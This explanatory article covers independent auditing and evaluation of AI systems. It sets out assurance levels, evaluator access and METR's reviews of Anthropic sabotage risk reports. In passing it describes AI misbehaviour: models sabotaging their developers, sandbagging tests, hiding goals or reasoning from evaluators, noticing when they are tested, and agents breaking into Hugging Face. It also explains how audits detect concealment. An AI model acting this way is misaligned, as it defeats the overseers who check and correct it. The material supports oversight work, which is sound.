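# Independent third-party review and external validation of AI systems

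## What third-party review is, and how it differs from testing, certification and self-assessment

A third-party review of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that builds it, by people outside that company who reach and report their own conclusions. Other industries have long relied on similar work, such as outside accountants checking company accounts and outside laboratories testing consumer products. In AI the practice is newer and its vocabulary is inconsistent. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), sorts the current proposals, which all go by some version of the same name. They include independent audits of particular uses of AI, private bodies that certify models, a government office that approves systems before release, and outsiders placed inside AI companies.

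A reader who finds "third-party review: pending" in a company's safety document can tell that someone outside the company is supposed to review something, but not who will review what, against which standard, or whether the public will ever see the result. These questions will come up more often. In December 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. "Pending" can also mean several things, from a reviewer not yet hired to a report not yet released, but it helps to know first what kind of review is pending.

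### First, second and third parties

The terms come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A first-party check is done by the organisation that makes or provides the thing. A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using it, such as a hospital that tries out software before buying. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the thing.

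A report written by an outsider may still be a self-assessment. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

The same definitions count regulators and consumer groups as second parties because they represent users. Writers on AI rarely follow this usage. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, counts pre-release tests by British and American government institutes as third-party assessment. In AI policy, a third party is roughly any outside body that reaches its own conclusions, whether or not it belongs to a government.

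### One chatbot, six kinds of check

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that gives medical advice. People type in their symptoms, and the chatbot tells them to rest, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The company claims that the advice is accurate, that the chatbot recognises emergencies, and that a doctor reads a sample of its conversations every week.

An **evaluation** tests what a model can do or tends to do, and is the easiest kind of check to run. Suppose testers give a medical chatbot 1,000 written cases on which a panel of doctors has already agreed, and it gets 930 right. That result applies to one version of the chatbot on those cases. It doesn't show whether frightened people who describe their symptoms badly would get equally good advice, or whether 93% is good enough, since the score doesn't include a pass mark. Using an outside tester makes the score more believable but doesn't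 resolve either question. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of AI systems and the organisations that run them. The narrower sense used here keeps test results separate from judgements about them. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

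In **red-teaming**, testers deliberately try to make the chatbot fail. They pose as nurses, bury the important symptom in a long, unrelated story, and rephrase the same question until one reply tells a man with crushing chest pain to lie down. One such reply proves that the failure can happen, but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. If a red team finds no failures, that shows only that those testers found none with the time and access they had.

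A company can do both kinds of test entirely in-house. **External validation** measures the system on data or in settings that the developer did not use to build it, ideally with other people in charge. For example, a hospital with no ties to the company might run the chatbot on its own patients' questions and have its own doctors mark the answers. If accuracy drops from 93% to 78%, the company's figure does not hold for that hospital's patients, and a clinic with an older population would need to run its own test. This kind of test does not show whether a doctor really reads those weekly conversations.

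The word "validation" can mislead here when used alone, because ISO/IEC give it another meaning. They define validation as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification as confirming that a claim about something that has already happened is true.

Checking the weekly reading calls for an **audit**, a third-party review that compares claims or practices with stated criteria and ends in a reported finding. The criteria must be set before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect. For the chatbot, an auditor might ask for the doctor's reading records and find that the reading stopped in March. The auditor might also pull conversation logs, interview staff, rerun some of the company's tests and check that the tested version is the one on sale.

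An audit cannot make up for weak criteria, though. If the company promised only that "a doctor is involved", it will probably pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as their own claims. They also point out that findings quickly go out of date. If a company relaxes a filter the week after the audit, the report no longer describes the product it sells.

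**Certification** is a third party's formal statement that something meets a set of requirements. Unlike an audit, which can report failure, a certificate is issued only when the assessment succeeds. ISO/IEC use the term only for third parties and call a company's own statement a declaration. A certificate for the chatbot would establish that, in the certifier's judgement, it met a named list of requirements on a certain date. It would not show buyers how close the chatbot came to failing. Buyers also need to read the list, because a certificate for data security has no bearing on the quality of medical advice. A certificate is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

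The certifier may in turn hold an **accreditation**, which is an authority's formal recognition that a reviewer is competent and independent enough to do the work. Accreditation does not assess the chatbot.

**Conformity assessment** is the term most likely to mislead. ISO/IEC uses it for any demonstration that something meets stated requirements, including testing, certification and even accreditation. European Union law uses it for the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the maker may carry out that procedure itself or may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the job. If a chatbot "has passed its conformity assessment" under EU law, someone, possibly the company itself, has made the case that it complies.

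### What any assurance job needs

Accountants call all of this work assurance. A practitioner gathers evidence and states a conclusion, so that people outside the company have better grounds for trusting what it reports. The accountants' rules also cover non-financial information. AUASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2017), an Australian standard that follows the international one and applied until December 2022, defines the parts of an assurance engagement in terms general enough to apply to a chatbot. The four parts are a subject, criteria, evidence and a reported conclusion.

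The subject is the thing under review. The ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, says the subject must be identifiable and open to consistent measurement. "The chatbot's safety" is too vague to meet that test, but a review could cover "the advice that version 4 gave in May to users who reported chest pain".

Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject. One might be that the chatbot told at least 99% of those users to call an ambulance. Without such a benchmark, two honest reviewers who disagree about the same logs have no way to settle it.

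The AUASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence, which it calls sufficiency, from its quality, which it calls appropriateness. Ten thousand conversations that the company picked by hand would be a large amount of poor evidence.

The reviewer puts the conclusion in a written report for the people who will rely on it. A reviewer who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion or, if that would not be adequate, decline to give one or withdraw from the job. The ICAEW lists a fifth element, a relationship among three parties: the reviewer, those responsible for the subject, and the users of the report. A review that only the company reads may improve the chatbot, but it doesn't help a patient judge whether to rely on it.

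Accountants also distinguish reviews by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the reviewer, usually the company, measures the subject and the reviewer checks the result, as when an outsider checks the company's claim of 93%. In a direct engagement, the reviewer does the measuring, as when an outsider writes 1,000 new cases to test the system. AI documents tend to use "external review" for both.

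### Reasonable and limited assurance

Any reviewer may give a clean report on a statement that is badly wrong. Accountants call this engagement risk, and they grade their work by how much they have reduced it.

For reasonable assurance, the reviewer works until the risk of error is acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the company's statement about its chatbot is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work and accepts a greater risk of error. The reviewer then words the conclusion negatively, reporting that they saw nothing that gave them cause to believe the statement is materially wrong. Limited assurance might rest on a few interviews and a small sample of the chatbot's logs, and reasonable assurance on months of records that the reviewer selected.

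The names are unhelpful because "reasonable" assurance sounds modest but is stronger than limited assurance. AUASB requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. But a reader who sees "nothing came to our attention" should ask how thoroughly the reviewer checked.

Neither grade is a guarantee. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job auditors take on. Brundage and colleagues extend the accountants' scale to four AI Assurance Levels, the lower two of which correspond to limited and reasonable assurance.

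### Checks inside the company and beyond it

Much of the checking at any large company is internal assurance, meaning checks by staff who answer to the company. The usual model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), has three layers. The first is the team that does the work and owns its risks, which at the chatbot company means the engineers who build and test the chatbot. The second is a risk function, perhaps a safety or compliance team, that advises and challenges the engineers. The third is internal audit, which examines how well the other two are managing risk and answers to the board instead of to management. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a new version of the model, issued in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) found the core structure unchanged.

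The layers differ in how independent they are. In its earlier paper, the IIA said that the risk function is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. Internal auditors are independent of management, which matters a good deal when a chief executive is pressing for a quick launch, but they are still part of the company. They report their findings to the company's own board, and patients may never hear of them.

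An outside reviewer, beyond the three layers, can offer independent assurance. This is a stricter standard than "third-party" because the reviewer's pay, appointment and right to publish must not depend on a favourable finding. A testing firm may be free of the chatbot company's control and still hope that the company will hire it again next year. Other industries have some evidence on how much this hope influences findings. A contract may also limit the right to publish by giving the company a redaction right, the power to remove non-public information from the reviewer's published report. Some such right is hard to avoid because companies have legitimate secrets, but it gives them some control over what the report says.

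Independence also tends to limit access, since outsiders usually see less than staff do. One response is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee.

### Frontier developers and risk reports

"Third-party review: pending" is likely to matter most in documents from frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do. As the best systems improve, an unchanged model can stop qualifying as frontier AI. Other definitions are based on the computing power or money used to develop a model, but Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk.

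The chatbot company is probably not a frontier developer. If it rents a general-purpose model and adds some medical instructions, the frontier developer is the firm it rents from. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business built on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with supporting evidence, that the risks from its models are acceptable. It goes further than a system card, which describes a model's properties and risks at release, because it argues for a conclusion. It resembles the safety case used in fields such as aviation, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A risk report is still first-party work, however long and candid it is. One marked "third-party review: pending" lacks an outsider's written conclusion about whether the argument holds.

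## What a full review covers: the frontier AI auditing proposal

The fullest published design for reviewing a frontier developer is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues. It came out alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new non-profit created by lead author Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The paper's co-authors come from universities, policy institutes and several organisations that already test or certify products, including METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that evaluate frontier models. Their involvement gives the paper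 a lot of practical detail, but some of the authors' employers would gain work if companies took up the proposal.

An auditor under this proposal checks a developer against both its own claims and outside standards, which requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues say nobody was yet doing such audits in full at the end of 2025, though they count a few reviews as early examples of the lowest level of audit.

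### What the auditor looks at

Under the proposal, an audit should cover four kinds of harm. People may deliberately use AI for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. Systems may behave in ways nobody intended, which includes loss of control, where humans can no longer monitor or correct an AI system. Outsiders or staff may steal or tamper with models and data. Some harms also grow out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The proposal compares this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of AI failures. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The audit would not cover slower changes, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

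To find these risks, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the overall risk the company poses. Brundage also made this case in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). The paper lists the records and interviews an auditor might want without assigning them to parts of the company, but most of them clearly belong to one of four areas.

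Products on public sale are the easiest to examine. A deployed chatbot has a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and sometimes a router that sends different questions to different models. The company can change any of these without changing the model. Auditors would ask for the live version with its safeguards on, the system prompt and routing rules, logs, monitoring dashboards and users' complaints. They would also ask for a "helpful-only" version with few safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the request. They would interview product staff and whoever runs the filters and handles reports of abuse. Testing also has to cover combinations of requests, since a model that refuses a harmful task in one chat may still help a user who splits it into harmless-looking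 parts.

Models that only staff use are harder to find. Developers have many of them: research models, previews for business partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who checks only the best-known product can miss a riskier model. So the auditor would ask for a list of models that shows which came from which, the permissions of each internal tool, and records of how the company used its computing hardware. For example, if declared training runs and products account for 70% of the computing power used in a quarter, the auditor should ask what the other 30% was used for. The auditor would interview the researchers who run training, the people who allocate hardware, and whoever approves a model for internal use. Brundage and colleagues concede that accounting for computing power in this way is technically hard, and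 that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to accept the company's figures without verifying them.

Information security needs its own examination because a company can protect its product well but its internal systems badly. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, can run it without any of the developer's filters. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. The auditor would want to know who can access the weights and how the company protects its training systems. The auditor would also want to see incident reports and the results of earlier security reviews, and would interview the security team. Many companies already hire specialists to try to break into their networks, and Brundage and colleagues would let that continue under separate contracts. The lead auditor would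 have to see the findings, because conventional security reviews may miss problems specific to AI, such as someone planting bad examples in the training data.

The last area is how the company makes safety decisions. The auditor would read release checklists, board minutes, approval emails and records of staff raising concerns. Interviews would include senior executives, board members and the staff who carry out the policies, because a written procedure doesn't show whether people follow it when a launch is late. The proposal would also allow for casual conversations with employees and observation of meetings. It reports no known explicit third-party assessment of a frontier company's safety culture at the time of writing, so this is the least tested part of the design.

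### Four levels of assurance

Few audits could do all of this, so Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much confidence they can give. The grade describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

An auditor can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access, all of them.

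| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | Deception it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says | None: the auditor would miss deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; full safety cases; hardware and incident records; interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud or long-running concealment |
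| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything and interview all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, but not sabotage of the monitoring or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several separate audit teams | That long-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a wholly new way round the checks | Determined, well-funded deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

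The proposal includes sample conclusions for each level. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors assume that the other side will cheat if it can. The proposal suggests that the United States and China might one day need audits like these to check each other's compliance with a shared safety standard.

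The frontier AI auditing proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally, largely because it is achievable now. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, it projected that the methods for AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon.

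The proposal's near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, the lowest level at which the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. The goal applies to these developers because they will tend to build the riskiest systems first. As an illustration, the proposal would include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. Independence requirements for the auditor also rise with the level. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between a developer and its auditor, and AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company fund the audit.

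The AAL-1 minimum is in tension with the argument for auditing whole companies. Brundage and colleagues admit that an AAL-1 audit reveals relatively little about the company beyond the system it examined, and that some professions would not call it an audit. They defend it as better than self-assessment alone. That seems right, but a company could truthfully advertise an AAL-1 audit that never considered its riskiest internal model.

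### Access to the model, information and time

Every assurance level depends on what the company lets the auditor see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers more detailed terms for describing what auditors need when they test models for dangerous abilities. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work.

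With black-box access before release, testers can find dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, particularly if they can turn off the filters and read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). But no one can try every possible prompt. Suppose a model would give a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send prompts and read the answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text as it wrote. The tester can multiply these probabilities across the forbidden answer to estimate the one-in-10,000 figure directly, at least for that wording. Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts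 miss.

With white-box access, testers can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and observe the effect. Charnock and colleagues expect this access to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed commercial model.

Information about the model helps testers decide what to try and how to interpret the results. Charnock and colleagues sort it into four groups (training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results and safety measures) and grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement that the company's findings don't conflict with the tester's. OpenAI gave METR a statement like this. Substantial disclosure would add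 methods, sample sizes and margins of error. Comprehensive disclosure would include the full reports and transcripts of attempts to break the model.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. With less than about three weeks, testers usually have to use tests they already have, and can't build new ones or rerun those that failed. Longer periods may delay a release, though, and the model may change so much during testing that the tested version is no longer the one on sale.

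Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels. AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 provides grey-box access and substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 provides white-box access, comprehensive information and more than 20 business days, perhaps for a model whose release depends on the outcome. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today. The main drawback is the security risk. Log-probabilities, for instance, can reveal details of a model's design. Companies can limit the risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and having them read sensitive documents on site.

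More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave is very hard to find from the outside, even for someone who has read all the training data, and extensive documentation is little use to a tester who has only four days. Access Levels are easy to confuse with AALs because their numbers are similar. An evaluator with AL3 access could test a model thoroughly without knowing who decided to release it or why, which an auditor at AAL-2 or above would need to know.

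### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer's risk report claims that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and that its filters stop users from getting help with one. The developer hires an auditor for an AAL-2 review.

The audit begins with a written scope that lists the claims, systems and risks the audit will cover, the criteria for assessing them, and what is excluded and why. If the audit excludes the company's internal coding agents, for example, readers of the report need to know. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to be free to adjust the scope later, because the most important problem may not be visible at the start.

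The contract then sets out each side's duties, what the auditor may publish and who settles disputes. The fee can't depend on the findings. The company promises not to train its models on the auditor's questions, because a model trained on them may pass without being any safer. Most evaluators negotiate such terms in private, one contract at a time. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has proposed a common minimum standard called AEF-1. The proposal also recommends pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. Here the auditor might choose 50 attack tasks and state in advance how many successes would contradict the company's claim.

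Next the company gives the auditor access, perhaps through company laptops or a supervised room on its premises. The auditor must not leak the model, and the company should not be able to watch the tests and prepare for them.

The auditor now has to gather evidence from documents, logs and interviews, and there may be a huge amount of it. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR's small team relied on AI systems to read much of this material, though it knew they were often unreliable. The reading used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, so the computing bill alone for this one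 incident falls within Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

For the cyberattack claim, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests to check the reported results, then runs the 50 private tasks. Other testers attack the filters as persistently as real criminals would. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. If the company withholds something without good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

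The auditor then drafts a report with the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning, reservations and recommendations. The company checks the draft for factual errors and may offer evidence that the auditor missed. For example, it might show that two of the successful attacks used a filter setting that no customer has. The company should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. The final record should include its objections and the auditor's answers. An arbitrator can handle any remaining disagreements.

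Some of the report will be too sensitive to publish, such as the exact wording that defeated a filter. Brundage and colleagues would send the full version to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. They suggest that the company publish a summary, along with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Because the company would write the version most people will read, it is very important that the auditor be free to refuse that statement.

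Published findings should state when they expire. A finding that depends on a certain model and filter should lapse when either one changes materially, though nobody has yet agreed what counts as material for AI. Follow-up includes checking whether the company acted on the recommendations. It also includes reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing the decisions involved after each major release or incident, and monitoring the live product's behaviour continuously by automated means.

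### Four kinds of criteria

The auditor of the cyberattack claim needs criteria to judge it against. The possible criteria differ in who sets them and in what a pass would mean.

The developer's own claims are the most readily available. Checking them can catch a false or exaggerated statement, but a vague promise, like the chatbot company's "a doctor is involved", is easy to keep. What the company chooses to write therefore shapes the audit. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that developers should publish a review of the evidence about their current and near-future risks, because publishing only arguments for safety would distort outsiders' understanding. An auditor who starts from such a review should have more to check, including evidence that doesn't help the company.

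Process standards set out what a company should do, such as having two people approve a release or restricting who can copy the weights. They may come from law, an industry body or the company's own policy. Auditors can check them fairly directly from records and interviews. But a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking.

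A risk threshold is a level of danger that the company must stay below, or at which it must add safeguards. In the example, the threshold might be the ability to break into a defended corporate network without human help. Risk thresholds come closer to what the public cares about, but developers set them differently. Brundage and colleagues say that companies' frameworks often treat risk as unacceptable only when it is very high. They mention, without endorsing, proposals for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and leave private bodies to find efficient ways of meeting it.

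Measured performance is a result on a defined test, such as filters blocking 98% of 5,000 attacks that the developer had never seen. These results can be used to compare companies if they all use the same test. But they are only useful to the extent that the test resembles real attacks, and the 2% that got through could include one that would cause serious harm.

These criteria depend on one another. An auditor can't use a threshold without a measurement that shows which side of it a model falls on. Testers can measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by putting it on a simulated network and seeing how far it gets, but it is much less clear what they should measure for loss of control.

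### Is auditing premature?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra calls auditing a valuable role for outside groups, but worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument concerns loss-of-control risk in particular.

Cotra starts with the problem that researchers haven't agreed on how to test whether an AI system would work against the people meant to control it, even as these systems become more capable. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but a good score may show only that training taught the model to game the test. Future risk is also hard to forecast. AI systems that speed up AI research could make their successors far more capable within months, so a finding that today's risk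 is low might not hold for long. Companies also don't make claims precise enough to prove or disprove, and in Cotra's view, none has made public claims that cover all the important questions about loss of control. Krywko made a related point in *Scientific American* that month, writing in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

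Cotra instead proposes that companies and outsiders produce much more evidence. Outside investigators would form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Publishing would let rival companies copy what works, since competitors find it hard to share details privately. It would also bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and let readers judge the investigators, whose verdicts no one could otherwise check. Shared safety standards could follow once people understand what companies are doing now and how well it works.

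Brundage and colleagues wrote eight months before Cotra, but they concede much of the same premise. They say that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, and that companies' claims about their safeguards are often vague. Under their proposal, though, auditors could look beyond those claims. Auditors would choose their own measures, apply informal best practice where formal standards are missing, and use criteria that experts develop for new risks. Brundage and colleagues also expect standards to improve as auditors who visit several companies learn which methods work. They point out that serious oversight in other industries often came only after a disaster. For example, American law began to require approval of drugs before sale after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

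Much of an audit also doesn't depend on measuring loss of control, so Cotra's objection has little force against that part. An auditor doesn't need a theory of how an AI system might escape human control to establish that too many people have access to the weights, that the live filter differs from the tested one, or that executives overrode the safety team.

Brundage and colleagues disagree more substantially with Cotra about publication. They argue that transparency isn't enough, because much of the important evidence is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. Cotra accepts that publication has limits, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its prompts and code. Still, an investigator who aims to publish the evidence asks for less trust than an auditor who publishes a conclusion and a summary. The two approaches need much the same access and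 contracts, so a company could arrange both.

Cotra's case is strongest against broad verdicts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit report might, for example, agree with the company that its models currently pose low risk. No auditor yet has a settled way to measure the risk of loss of control. An honest auditor could describe the tests, the safeguards and how staff used them, but would have to present any overall verdict as a judgement.

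## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote its first risk report in 2025 as practice for requirements its own safety policy might later impose. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In this kind of review, the developer supplies the argument and an outsider judges whether it holds. Cotra's complaint that companies seldom make claims precise enough to disprove also applies to these reports, and METR made a similar complaint about parts of them.

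### How METR reviews an argument

A risk report bases its main conclusion, such as "the risk is very low", on a handful of claims, which are supported by test results, staff observations and descriptions of safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) set the pattern for reviewing these reports. For each major claim, METR asks whether Anthropic has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim, either because of the report or because of something it knows from elsewhere.

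METR also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn the conclusion. METR marked no issues as critical in its first three reviews.

The reviews consisted mostly of reading, asking questions and following up on the answers, and testing played a smaller part. METR based its opinion partly on earlier measurements of how long a software task various Claude models could complete, but it had not made those measurements for the reviews.

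### The pilot report, October 2025

The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It considered nine routes to sabotage, such as a model undermining safety research or distorting decisions inside a government. It also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

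METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and dated its review 28 October, two days after it saw the last version of the report. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and a draft review by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also received sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a past decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomous ability.

METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no special reason to think the test results were misleading. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why.

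Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to make its written reasoning look good may produce reasoning that is a worse guide to what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In its account, METR does not suggest that the original answer was dishonest, but the mistake would have remained if METR had accepted that answer without asking for details.

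METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion for all nine routes and said that, taken together, the evidence for the most important parts of the report was rigorous enough. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have bad aims that it never put into words, which tests that rely on its written reasoning could miss. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience of earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so it "mostly agreed" with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

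An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues in the meantime, which improved the report. But METR published only the final review, so readers could learn how many issues the draft had listed but could not see most of the ones that were removed.

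### The Claude Opus 4.6 report, March 2026

METR changed this practice for its next review. Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. On 12 March METR published a review of each version and told readers to rely on the review of the February text because that was Anthropic's original version.

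Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time across eight routes. The non-public material was also similar. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists a draft of the internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR thought that disclosing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could safely have released some of the information in one of them.

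Between the two versions, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In one of these issues, METR had wanted Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in testable terms.

METR softened other objections after Anthropic privately sent it information that readers of the report did not have. For example, METR had doubts about Anthropic's scan for training exercises that rewarded a model for seeking power. After Anthropic sent more information, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor, although it also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the exercises, which staff had given a basic check by hand. Anthropic also told METR that an experiment Anthropic had run had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined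 to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two main objections. The more serious was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to show whether the model had dangerous goals. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied closely enough how this affected the results. METR also knew of some low-level misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

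METR also objected that the report gave little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR was not confident that the survey would detect a worrying new ability as it emerged.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore depended partly on events after the model's release, whereas in its October 2025 review it had found the report's evidence sufficient.

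### The staff survey, May 2026

The next review centred on the survey. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* included a section on automated research and development (R&D), which covered the danger that a model could do the work of scientists and engineers well enough to speed up something catastrophic. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic two versions on 27 April, and published both in May.

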